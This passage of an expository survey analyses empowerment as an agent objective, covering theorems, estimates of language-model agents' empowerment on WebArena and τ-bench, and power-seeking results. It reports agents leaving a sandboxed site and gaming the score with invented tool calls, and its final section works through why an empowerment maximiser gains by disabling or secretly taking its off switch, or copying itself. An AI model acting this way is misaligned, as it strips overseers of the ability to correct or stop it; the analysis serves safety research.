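Ji and colleagues give a partial answer in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, with a theorem for worlds that have finitely many states. An agent has learned a set of skills that start from a state s₀. Somebody then announces a reward for every state, and the agent picks the skill that earns the most on average. The theorem concerns how much it can expect to earn this way before anyone knows what the rewards will be. It uses four quantities:

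- r(s) is the reward in state s. It comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/b(s), independently for each state.
- b(s) is a reference distribution over states. In the simplest case it gives all n states the same probability, so every reward has a variance of n and no state is more likely than another to be valuable.
- J(s₀) is the average reward that the best skill earns in the future state S₊, averaged again over all the rewards that somebody might announce.
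- I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀) is the effective empowerment of the skills, which equals the potential empowerment of s₀ if the agent has learned the best possible set.

Theorem 4.3 then states that

J(s₀) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀) / (c√(2π)), where c is about 0.8

The information here is in natural units. In bits, the return is at least 0.34 times the effective empowerment. Good and bad rewards cancel out, so an agent with no choice of skill would earn 0 on average. J therefore measures what the agent gains by being able to choose.

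The reward in each state has variance 1/b(s) so that the result doesn't depend on how finely we divide the world into states. If we split each room in two and count the halves as separate states, the reward in each half has twice the variance, but the agent spends half as much time there, so the distribution of returns stays the same.

The proof has two steps. First, the best skill earns at least as much as any particular skill, and at least as much as the average of all the skills. Since rewards average 0, the larger of these two amounts is, on average, half the gap between them. The gap is wide when the particular skill leads to a mix of states that differs greatly from the average mix. Second, mutual information can be high only if the skills lead to mixes of states that differ from their average. High empowerment therefore widens the gap, which raises the best skill's return.

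For example, suppose an agent stands in front of several doors, each of which reliably leads to its own room. If we count only the rooms as states, we can calculate both the floor and the actual return:

| Rooms | Empowerment (bits) | Floor under the return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.54 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 1.14 | 4.87 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 2.28 | 25.08 |

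The floor holds in every row, but with 100 rooms it is less than a tenth of the actual return. It is also far too low when the skills barely differ. Ji and colleagues conclude that the theorem is most informative when an agent has strong control over a small number of distinguishable outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows the rewards and where each skill leads. A real agent would have to learn both, and the theorem leaves out the time this would take.

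### Two reliable doors or three unreliable ones

A higher floor does not guarantee a higher return. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From the first, the agent can reach either of two rooms with certainty. From the second, it has three skills, each aimed at a different room. Each skill reaches its intended room with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. The first state has more empowerment (1 bit against 0.57) but a lower return (0.80 against 0.95). An empowerment maximiser would therefore choose the first state, even though the second is the better choice for an agent preparing for an unknown reward.

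This particular reversal depends on the scale of the rewards, which have a variance of 2 in the two-room world and 3 in the three-room world. If both starting states belonged to the same world, all the rooms would have the same variance. With a variance of 1, the two-room state would also have the higher return, 0.56 compared with 0.55. The reversal returns if the doors are slightly more reliable. With the earlier doors, which lead to the right room 80% of the time, the three-room state has lower empowerment, at 0.66 bits, but a higher return, at 0.59.

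The two measures disagree because unreliability lowers empowerment more than it lowers expected return. When the reliability of the three doors drops from 100% to 80%, expected return falls by 30%, in proportion to the loss of control over where the agent ends up. Empowerment falls by 58%, because even occasional errors make it much harder to infer which skill the agent was using from the room it ends up in.

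### A thousand positions in one centimetre

The theorem does not hold in continuous worlds. Suppose a robot can move in one step to any of 1,024 positions along a strip one centimetre long, and it stays where it stops. With γ = 0.9, its empowerment is 9 bits. If the reward varies smoothly, by at most 1 per metre, the best position can be worth at most 0.009 more than the worst, so the robot gains almost nothing from its choice. A second robot can reach only two positions, ten metres apart. Its empowerment is 0.9 bits, but one position can be worth up to 9 more than the other.

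If the first robot could stop exactly at any point on the strip, its empowerment would be infinite, but its choice would still be worth no more than 0.009. Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the region is.

The finite theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the rewards in different states are unrelated, even if the states are almost identical. This is unrealistic for most physical tasks. If a cup is in roughly the right place on a table, moving it by a tenth of a millimetre makes no difference to the reward.

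Practical methods have the same problem. The simulated ant, for example, made its skills recognisable by twitching differently. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) add a fixed amount of noise to the agent's actions so that the score reflects how far apart the skills' paths are.

### Rewards in the wrong place

The theorem also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the states. Suppose one corridor leads to the two reliable doors, another leads to the three unreliable ones, and only the rooms behind the unreliable doors contain rewards. An empowerment maximiser still takes the first corridor, because it gives 1 bit of empowerment instead of 0.66, and so earns no reward.

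Ji and colleagues show that if some patterns of reward are more likely than others, the floor shrinks in proportion to the spread of the least likely pattern. If the rewards never follow that pattern, the floor is 0. They also construct worlds in which an agent's empowerment can be made as large as we like, yet the agent gains nothing from it. For instance, an agent might be able to reach any of a thousand rooms, but whatever the reward is, it is the same in every room.

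Ji and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is not true in general for empowerment as researchers currently define it. It does hold, as a lower bound, if the world has a limited number of meaningfully different outcomes and nobody knows which of them will matter. The second condition is close to the situation for which Klyubin and colleagues first proposed empowerment, but it poorly describes most work that people give to machines, where a few outcomes matter a great deal and the rest hardly at all.

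### Learning a later task

Experiments with learning agents give similarly mixed results. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a grid world with empowerment as their only reward, then gave them a goal square to reach. The pre-training helped the agents learn this second task faster. But with a horizon of 32 steps, nearly all squares had the same empowerment, as they do on the five-by-five grid with a horizon of eight. They therefore added up the empowerment for one step, two steps and so on, giving less weight to longer horizons.

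A grid is a favourable test of the hypothesis, because an empowerment maximiser prefers the central squares, which are also good places to wait for a goal that could appear anywhere.

Garg and colleagues tested empowerment on simulated tasks that give an agent no reward until it reaches a goal. Their method estimates potential empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour, without any new trials. It learns where each skill would lead by chaining together single recorded steps, so the recordings can come from an agent that was doing something else. When they added the estimate as a bonus, agents succeeded more often at some tasks and about as often as without it at the others.

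Maximising empowerment may also help an agent learn what to ignore. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) trained simulated robots to learn distinguishable skills, with meaningless, randomly changing numbers added to their observations. The robots' internal descriptions of the world responded at least a thousand times more strongly to the real variables than to the meaningless ones. A second agent that learned a task from these descriptions earned more reward than one that learned from the raw observations.

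But the descriptions leave out everything that the agent neither controls nor needs for control. For example, a robot that should stop when a light is red could learn to ignore the light, because the light has no effect on how the robot moves. No later training on the same descriptions could then teach it to stop at the right time. Bastankhah and colleagues guarantee that the descriptions contain enough information only for rewards that do not depend on such variables.

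Before these experiments, *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) compared empowerment with task reward in recorded behaviour from four environments. The correlations were 0.48, 0.61, 0.00 and 0.59, and 0.41 for all four combined. Two measures related to curiosity did slightly better overall, with 0.54 for the variety of what the agent saw and 0.49 for how much it learned. Empowerment was therefore a moderate guide to success in every environment but the third, where the other two measures also did badly.

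### Estimating empowerment from text

A language model agent reads a description of its situation, such as the text of a web page, and writes its next action, such as clicking on a link. Developers usually evaluate these agents on handwritten tasks, which take a lot of work to produce and cover only what their writers thought of. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) proposes empowerment as an additional measure that doesn't require scoring tasks. Its version of the hypothesis is that agents with higher effective empowerment earn more reward on average across many goals.

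Song and colleagues define effective empowerment as the mutual information between the agent's next action and a state some random number of steps later, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits. Unlike the measure based on skills, this one uses only a single action as the input. As with any effective empowerment, an agent that always did the same thing in the same state would score 0, however capable it was. They therefore vary the agents' behaviour by giving them many different goals. The estimator is not given the goals or the rewards.

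Text makes the calculation harder because there are many ways to describe the same state. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a program that counts outcomes would treat them as two. Song and colleagues' algorithm, EELMA (for "Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents"), works as follows:

1. A small language model converts each description and action into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
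2. A neural network sees the current description and learns to pick out the one that really came later from a batch of descriptions, most of them from other runs.
3. The network also learns to do this when it sees the agent's action as well.
4. The difference between its two scores shows how much the action helped. The average difference is the estimate of effective empowerment.

Suppose a page has four links to different pages, and the agent follows each equally often. If we don't know which link the agent clicked, each of the four pages has a probability of one quarter. Knowing the link raises the probability of the correct page to 1, a gain of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

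Steps 2 and 3 each maximise a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It can even be negative, although mutual information cannot.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two games small enough to calculate empowerment directly. The games were a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Across the games, the *rank correlation* between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculation was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the two measures put everything in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, and one surrounded by boxes it could push had the most, much as in Klyubin and colleagues' simulations.

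They then had another language model rephrase the descriptions. On the grid, EELMA's typical error for individual states was 0.05 bits, against 0.30 for direct counting. The Tower of Hanoi result was less reassuring. EELMA's typical error was still lower than that of direct counting, but its average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the true value of 0.295.

Within the games, empowerment and reward rose and fell together. When Song and colleagues stopped telling the agents to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and the agents also earned less reward. Adding more boxes or disks made more control available to the agents, but it also widened the gap between the empowerment they achieved and the most they could have achieved.

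### Websites and customer service

Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out realistic tasks, such as finding the price range of a printer. They compared empowerment with discounted reward, which is higher if the agent finishes a task in fewer steps. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of the four domains (GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages of a shop). There was no clear relationship in the fourth, Shopping.

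The high correlations are based on very few models and depend heavily on GPT-4o, which came first on both measures in all three domains. The other models ranked less consistently across the two measures. On Reddit, o3 earned twice as much discounted reward as GPT-4o-mini, but its estimated empowerment was slightly lower (0.39 bits against 0.42). The correlations also depend partly on using discounted reward to measure success. On Reddit, o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o (17% against 14%), although GPT-4o had nearly twice its empowerment.

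When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39. With 16 points, a correlation this strong would appear by chance more than one time in ten. The correlation fell partly because websites differ in how much control they offer. GPT-4o had 0.69 bits of empowerment in Shopping and 0.46 on the shop's administration pages, but earned about the same reward in both. Someone could therefore use the score, with some caution, to compare agents on one website, but not to compare an agent's abilities across websites.

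Song and colleagues suggest that the agents in Shopping had no trouble getting around the site and failed because they reasoned badly about prices. More control would not have helped them. This resembles the third limit on the theorem, since the agents could reach many different pages but the reward depended on something else.

On the test copy of Reddit, Qwen's empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3, though it did poorly at the tasks. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the test environment for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. These pages added to the variety of states it could reach, which inflated its score. Song and colleagues call leaving the environment "jailbreaking", but they also suggest that the model often confused the copy with the real site. The score was misleading as a measure of ability but useful as a sign that the agent was somewhere it should not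 have been.

They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers by calling software tools, for example to change a booking. In the airline domain, larger models had more empowerment (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits) and earned more reward. In the retail domain, where the models completed only 3 to 7% of tasks, the smaller models had more empowerment. They called many different tools that did not exist, and each call produced its own error message. The estimator counted this as control because the agent's choice of call determined which error message it saw next.

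Redundant actions add nothing to empowerment, but a hundred ways to fail count as a hundred outcomes if each failure looks different, for example because it produces a different error message. A designer could treat all error messages as one outcome, but would have to decide in advance which differences matter.

Simpler measures of variety did worse than empowerment. Across the six combinations of model and domain in τ-bench, empowerment had a correlation of 0.71 with reward, while the variety of states visited had a correlation of −0.71, because the more capable models made fewer different tool calls. Six points are too few for a firm conclusion, but the contrast fits the theory, which distinguishes control from variety alone.

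The games also included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. All these models are old by late 2026. On WebArena, none of the three OpenAI models completed more than 18% of the tasks in any domain, and a measure that distinguishes weak agents from very weak ones may not distinguish between strong ones. If success depends mainly on judgement once agents can navigate freely, Shopping may be a better guide to current agents than the other three domains.

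### Logging in

The experiment most relevant to safety involved logging in. WebArena normally logs the agent in to the shop's administration pages automatically. Song and colleagues removed this step, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before it could do its task. They describe that page as hidden, but the agent's instructions gave the page's address and said it contained the login details, so the agent had permission to use them.

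Logging in earned no reward in itself. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs, GPT-4o-mini on none of 182, and GPT-4o without memory on none of 20.

EELMA then scored each action in which GPT-4o typed a username or password. Correct entries averaged 0.268 bits and wrong ones averaged −0.094 bits, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. The negative figure is an estimation error, and Song and colleagues advise comparing scores with one another instead of relying on their absolute values.

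The details fit the interpretation less well. The correct password opens the administration pages, and a correct username achieves nothing without it, so we would expect the correct password to score highest. The table averages over individual actions, so its figures differ slightly from the averages over runs above.

| Entry | Number of actions | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct username | 458 | 0.448 |
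| Wrong username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Correct password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Wrong password | 265 | −0.152 |

Correct usernames scored about twice as high as correct passwords, which scored only slightly higher than wrong usernames. The difference between correct and wrong usernames was not statistically significant, though there were only 22 wrong ones. Correct usernames may score high because they suggest that the agent has found the login details and will probably get in at the next step. The score would then rise before the agent gains access as well as when it does.

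Song and colleagues conclude that effective empowerment could help to detect when an agent gains access to a restricted area or takes over administrator privileges, without anyone having to list such actions in advance. The experiment supports a modest version of this claim. On average, the score distinguished entries that opened up new possibilities from those that did not, even though the estimator was not given a definition of a password. The score might help people choose which parts of a long record to read first.

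The login result is much weaker evidence that EELMA could work as an automatic alarm. The statistical test compares correct login attempts with wrong ones, whereas an alarm would have to distinguish a login from all the ordinary clicks around it. Song and colleagues do not report how often such an alarm would miss a login or go off falsely. EELMA also learns from recorded runs, so it may not detect a kind of access that no agent in its data has gained. Its score does not depend on whether the agent had permission, so it would not distinguish an authorised login from one made with a stolen password.

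These agents were ordinary language models working on tasks, and none was trying to increase its empowerment. Song and colleagues measured their behaviour afterwards. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, describing this work as an evaluation of how empowerment and reward are related, without any training to increase empowerment. GPT-4o logged in because its task required it, so the experiment is not evidence that an agent rewarded for control would look for passwords.

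Training on the score could also change what it measures. Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA as a future training objective, but they warn that agents might learn to game it or explore in unsafe ways. Their results show that an agent can raise its score without doing the task better by inventing tool calls that fail in different ways or by leaving for other websites.

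## Empowerment and power-seeking

GPT-4o logged in to the shop's administration pages because it had a task to do there. This is a small example of *instrumental power-seeking*, in which an agent gains control because control helps it reach some other goal. An empowerment maximiser engages in *intrinsic power-seeking*, because its reward is control itself.

We can see the difference in the grid where an agent needs a key to enter some of the squares. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for standing on one particular square. If that square is behind the lock, the agent fetches the key, goes there and stays, even if it can do very little from there. If the square is in the hallway, the agent ignores the key. An empowerment maximiser fetches the key in both cases and then waits in the middle of the grid. Seeing an agent pick up the key is therefore not enough to tell which kind it is.

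The best-known theorems about power-seeking concern the instrumental kind. They use a different measure of power from empowerment, so we have to compare the two measures before applying the theorems to empowerment.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they imagine drawing a reward function at random and working out the best return the agent could get from its current state. They average this over all the reward functions that might be drawn, with two adjustments. They leave out the reward of the current state, since the agent is already there, and they rescale the total so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

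POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the discounted total reward from s under the best policy for R.

For example, suppose every state has a reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In a shutdown state, the agent gets the same reward at every step whatever it does, so its POWER is the average of one random draw, which is 1/2. Now suppose the agent is in a room with a door to a second room, and can stay in either. It will choose the room with the higher reward, so its POWER is the average of the higher of two random draws, which is 2/3.

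A third agent can step out of its room into a corridor, but it has to return on the next step. If the corridor has the higher reward, the agent can only collect it every other step, so its POWER is lower than it would be with two rooms.

| State | POWER (γ = 0.9) | n-step empowerment, for any n (bits) | Potential empowerment with a random horizon (γ = 0.9, bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
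| Room and corridor | 0.59 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Two rooms | 0.67 | 1 | 0.76 |

Shutdown ranks last on all three measures, but POWER depends on which rewards are likely. Turner and colleagues point out that if only the shutdown state carries a reward, that state has the highest POWER. Its empowerment is 0 whatever the rewards are.

### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on one assumption about which rewards are likely. They therefore take any reward function and shuffle it, assigning the same rewards to different states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if at least as many shuffles favour the first option as favour the second.

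The robot on nine squares is an example. It can stay forever on any of the nine squares or in the state "off". Suppose these ten states have ten different rewards, and the robot maximises its long-run average reward. Its best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. "Off" has the highest reward in one-tenth of the ways to assign the rewards to the states, so in the other nine-tenths the robot never presses the switch.

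Their main theorem generalises this count. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome specifies which states the agent keeps visiting and how often. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, ending up in the larger set is optimal for most reward functions. The theorem has several conditions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can observe its state fully.
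- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function.
- It maximises average reward over the long run, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1.
- Swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and the outcomes in these two sets share no states with the remaining outcomes that could be uniquely best.

A related result holds for every discount factor, but it requires the options to match much more closely, including in the order in which the agent visits states. Real environments rarely have such exact symmetries.

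A corollary applies the theorem to shutdown. An agent tends not to stay forever in any given state if it could stay in others instead. It can pass through an ordinary state and move on, but it can never leave a shutdown state, so it tends to avoid entering one. For most reward functions, for example, a robot may cross the centre of a room but will not stop there for good. An empowerment maximiser often does stop there, because the centre gives it the most options.

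Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot moving through a room with a vase. Breaking the vase is irreversible, so most reward functions give the robot a reason not to break it straight away.

### When gaining power is a detour

The theorem does not imply that an optimal agent always moves towards the state with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with 2/3. With random rewards, the path to the *less* powerful state is optimal two times in three. The agent can reach every final outcome from the more powerful state that it can from the other, and one more. But the outcome with the highest reward is usually one they share, and the path through the less powerful state leads to it more directly.

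An agent that knows its goal has no use for options that do not serve that goal. POWER still counts those options because it averages over many goals, and empowerment counts them too.

Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, because learned policies are rarely optimal and agents in most real tasks can observe only part of the world. Counting shuffled reward functions also does not give the probability that a real system will seek power, because designers do not choose reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues add that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. Some critics also dispute the claim that an agent's avoiding shutdown would lead to catastrophe.

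Later work relaxes the assumption that agents are optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli consider a range of decision-makers, including some that act randomly and some that learn from their environment. A decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing some parameter, such as its goal, redirects it to different outcomes. In a doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) concludes that incentives to seek power arise under many decision-making procedures besides optimal ones. The argument now covers many more kinds of decision-maker, but it still compares many possible settings of the same one.

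### Two cases where empowerment gives odd results

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is better suited than empowerment to Markov decision processes. They object first that the horizon for n-step empowerment has to be chosen by hand and takes no account of the agent's discount factor. The choice can matter even at very long horizons. Suppose a robot starts in a hub with doors to four rooms, must move at every step, and can leave each room only by returning to the hub. After an odd number of steps, it can be in any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number, it is always back in the hub, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore has no limit as the horizon grows.

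Their second case is like a small railway. A traveller takes a train to station A or B, then another to terminus C or D, and stays there. On one network, trains from A run only to C and trains from B only to D. On the other, trains run from both stations to both termini. On either network, however many steps the traveller takes, there are two places they could end up, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

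But the linked network gives the traveller more control over the journey. If there is a reward at A and another at D, only a traveller on the linked network can collect both. N-step empowerment does not capture this because it measures only control over where the journey ends.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a different definition might fix these problems, and suggest measuring the capacity of the channel from actions to whole trajectories. Two of the later definitions are candidates. Ji and colleagues use one that still measures a single future state, but at a random time. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* uses directed information, which covers a whole sequence of observations. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces this change back to Capdepuy. The table shows how each definition handles the two cases.

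| Measure | Hub with four rooms | Separate railway lines | Linked railway lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-step empowerment (bits) | 2 if n is odd, 0 if n is even | 1 | 1 |
| One state at a random time, γ = 0.9 (bits) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whole sequence of observations (bits) | 2 over two steps, 4 over four | 1 | 2 |
| POWER, γ = 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Using a random time removes the alternation, because the time can be odd or even. As γ approaches 1, the hub's score approaches 1 bit. But the two railways still get the same score, because this definition uses the traveller's position at only one time. That position may reveal the choice of station or the choice of terminus, but never both. Letting the traveller react to each state does not help, since nothing unpredictable happens on the way.

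Measuring whole sequences distinguishes the railways, as Turner and colleagues suggested it would. The total for the hub now grows with the horizon, but a designer could divide it by the number of steps. The drawback is that the measure counts every distinguishable route as a separate outcome. On the five-by-five grid, going north and then east counts as a different outcome from going east and then north, even if nobody cares which way the robot went.

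POWER also differs between the railways, but only slightly when γ is 0.9. The difference disappears as γ approaches 1, because the one step at the first station becomes negligible compared with the unlimited time spent at the terminus.

Even with these repairs, empowerment differs from POWER. With rewards between 0 and 1, the three doors that work 80% of the time have a POWER of 0.675, slightly more than the 0.667 of the two reliable doors, although the reliable doors have more empowerment. The rankings differ because POWER measures how well an agent could do on average, while empowerment measures how well its choices can be inferred from what happens.

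POWER is therefore the more natural measure of what an agent could achieve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise bases its measure of human power on the ability to reach many different goals, and contrasts it with the information-theoretic measure. But an agent built to maximise empowerment will do so even where that measure gives odd results.

### Whether an ideal reward maximiser also maximises empowerment

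Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideal reward maximiser seeks power both as a means to future reward and as a direct consequence of maximising empowerment. The distinction between instrumental and intrinsic power-seeking would matter less if every sufficiently capable agent had both.

Their ideal agent is AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each one based on its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. A later design, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching every possible plan. It keeps a collection of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well. We call the resulting mixture ζ (zeta) and the optimal policy π*.

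The argument has four steps:

1. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty to Self-AIXI for the divergence D(π*‖ζ), which measures how far the mixture is from the optimal policy.
2. As the agent learns, its mixture approaches the optimal policy, so the divergence falls to 0.
3. They derive a formula in which *variational empowerment*, an estimate of empowerment, equals the true value minus this divergence, added up over the steps ahead.
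4. When the divergence reaches 0, variational empowerment is therefore at its maximum. They conclude that the ideal agent maximises empowerment and so seeks states where it has many options.

The last step does not follow. Variational empowerment is the same kind of lower bound as Mohamed and Rezende's, and the divergence is the gap between the bound and the true value. Closing the gap makes the estimate exact without giving the agent any more control. The "max" in the formula ranges over ways of estimating empowerment, not over states the agent could visit.

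A better decoder raised the estimate for the robot with the wiring fault from 0.32 bits to its maximum of 0.53, but it didn't change what the robot could do.

An ideal reward maximiser can even give up all its control. For the robot that loses a point for every step it runs, the optimal policy is to press the switch. As Self-AIXI learns this, the mixture approaches the optimal policy and the divergence falls to 0, as the argument requires, but the robot ends up in a state with an empowerment of 0. The penalty moves the agent towards the policy that earns the most reward, whether that policy gains or gives up control.

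The formula's "true value" is also problematic. Hayashi and Takahashi define empowerment as a maximum over all distributions of actions, but then use the optimal policy's actions. At best, this gives the effective empowerment of that policy. In a deterministic world with a single best plan, the optimal agent always does the same thing, so its effective empowerment is 0 bits, however many options it has.

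Their definition of the outcome as the agent's history causes a further problem, because the history includes the agent's past actions. Anyone with the history can see which actions the agent took, so if we take the definition literally, every state with the same number of available actions has the same empowerment. This includes a shutdown state, if the history still records the actions that the agent attempts there.

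Step 2 is also weaker than it looks. The earlier work on Self-AIXI proves that the agent's expected reward approaches the best possible, but its policy need not approach one particular optimal policy if several are equally good. The original Self-AIXI also has no divergence penalty, so it lacks the term that Hayashi and Takahashi interpret as empowerment.

A narrower claim still holds. Hayashi and Takahashi imagine an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it has a lot of control and one where it has little. An agent with an explicit empowerment bonus would prefer the region with more control, but that preference comes from the bonus somebody added. AIXI might make the same choice because more control could lead to more reward later, which is ordinary instrumental power-seeking. Hayashi and Takahashi suggest that a designer could reduce the bonus over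 time until external reward dominates.

### What carries over to an empowerment maximiser

One of Turner and colleagues' results holds in a stronger form for potential empowerment. They prove that a state has at least as much POWER as another, for most distributions of rewards, if it has "more options", meaning that the ways of visiting states from it include a copy of all the useful ways of visiting states from the other. Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is the radius of the set of reachable futures. Relabelling states doesn't change this radius and adding futures can't reduce it, so a state with more options always has at least as much potential empowerment.

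Empowerment is a single reward function, so we can check directly whether it favours avoiding shutdown, without the theorem that counts how many reward functions do. A shutdown state has a total empowerment of 0, the lowest possible, and any state from which the agent will have some control has a higher total. An optimal empowerment maximiser that can choose between the two will therefore avoid shutdown.

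This argument works for any discount factor above 0 and in a noisy world, and it doesn't require symmetry or shuffling. But it assumes that shutdown leaves the agent with no control, and that the agent has an alternative that leaves it with some.

The warning about optimal policies still applies, because a real agent has to discover what it can do. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with two states that each have an astronomical number of actions. In the first, half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. In the second, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and the rest to a fifth. An agent that knew every action would have more POWER in the second state, because it could choose from three endings instead of two. But an agent that tries actions at random will almost never find the third or fourth ending, so in practice the first state gives it more power.

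Empowerment has the same problem. If the outcome is measured after one action, the first state has a potential empowerment of 1 bit and the second has 1.58 bits. An agent that estimated its empowerment from experience would score the first at about 1 bit and the second at about 0, so it would go to the first state, even though it could have more control in the second.

To predict what a learning agent that maximises empowerment will do, we need to know what it has learned about its own control, including how much control it expects to have after somebody switches it off. Turner and Tadepalli's extension to learning agents is not enough to make this prediction, because it compares the outcomes of many different goals, and this agent has only one.

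## Whether an empowerment maximiser would resist shutdown and interference

The argument that an empowerment maximiser would resist being switched off, with dangerous results, has five premises:

1. Empowerment is never negative, and it is zero once the agent is off.
2. The agent's model of the world includes shutdown, and its horizon is long enough for shutdown to matter.
3. Some of the agent's actions change the chance of shutdown.
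4. Nothing else in the agent's objective outweighs the control it would lose.
5. Resisting shutdown would harm people.

The first four premises imply that resistance is the agent's best policy. Whether this would harm anyone is a separate question.

### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, an agent lives in a building with eight rooms. At each step it can go to any other room or stay where it is, and its actions never fail. If the outcome is the room it is in one step later, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

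At each step, a person also presses the agent's off switch with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. When they press it, the outcome is "off", which reveals nothing about the agent's action. The outcome carries information about the action only 80% of the time, so the agent's empowerment is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 bits.

With γ = 0.9, an agent that leaves the switch alone can expect a discounted total of 2.4 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …) = 2.4/0.28 ≈ 8.6. The factor 0.72 is γ multiplied by the 80% chance that the agent is still running after each step.

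Now suppose the agent can disable the switch by spending one step in its current room, during which the person may still press it. The agent collects 2.4 bits in that step. With probability 0.8, it then has 3 bits at every step for ever, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The total is 2.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 = 24, nearly three times as much.

| Discount factor | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Gain from disabling |
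|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| 0.99 | 11.5 | 240.0 | 228.5 |

A fully myopic agent, with a discount factor of 0, gains nothing by disabling the switch. Every other agent in the table does better by disabling it, and the gain grows steeply with the discount factor.

The agent could gain even more empowerment by taking the switch and keeping it. It would then have nine possible outcomes, the eight rooms and "off", and an empowerment of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The long-run value of owning a working switch is 31.7, compared with 30 for disabling it. An empowerment maximiser would therefore rather own its off switch than destroy it, although it would never press the switch. An inspector who checked only that the switch still worked would not detect that the agent had taken it.

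### Whether being off means having no control

A switched-off agent has zero empowerment if shutdown is absorbing, as *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) also notes.

One objection is that people often switch machines off only temporarily. Suppose the person in the example restarts the agent with probability 0.5 at each step. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 18.1 instead of 8.6, and disabling it is worth 28.1. The prospect of a restart cuts the gain from disabling the switch by about a third, but the agent still loses control while it is off.

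Another objection is that an agent's effects can outlast it. If the agent moves a box to one of eight places just before the person presses the switch, the box's position still shows what the agent did. Counting that position as the outcome raises the agent's empowerment before shutdown from 2.4 to 3 bits. Its empowerment after shutdown remains zero, so disabling the switch is still worth much more than leaving it alone (24.6 compared with 10.7).

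Shutdown is harder to ensure when an agent can copy itself. An agent that has started a second copy of itself elsewhere could let people switch off the first and lose little control, if the designer's measure of control covers both. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna suggest counting an agent as safely shut down only if it has created no remote subagents, but they note this may be difficult to measure in practice.

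### What the agent knows about its switch

An agent acts on its estimate of its empowerment, and Salge and colleagues point out that a poor model of the world can distort this estimate. If the agent's model assigns zero probability to the switch being pressed, the agent scores its state at 3 bits whether the switch works or not. If the model puts the probability at 1% per step instead of 20%, the apparent gain from disabling the switch is only about 2.5. An agent that nobody has ever switched off may therefore have learned no reason to resist shutdown.

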